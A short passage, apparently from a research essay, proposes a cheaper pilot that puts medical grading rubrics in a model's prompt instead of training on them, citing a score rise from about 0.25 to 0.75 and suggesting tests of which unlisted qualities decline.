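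A cheaper pilot would put the criteria in the prompt instead of training the model on them. When Mahmoud and colleagues showed the original model the medical rubrics, its score from the panel rose from about 0.25 to 0.75, higher than training with GPT-4o-mini achieved without the rubrics in the prompt. Researchers could vary how many criteria they show the model and measure the qualities they leave out. This would test how a model follows instructions rather than how it responds to optimization, but it could identify the qualities most likely to decline before anyone pays for 63 training runs.
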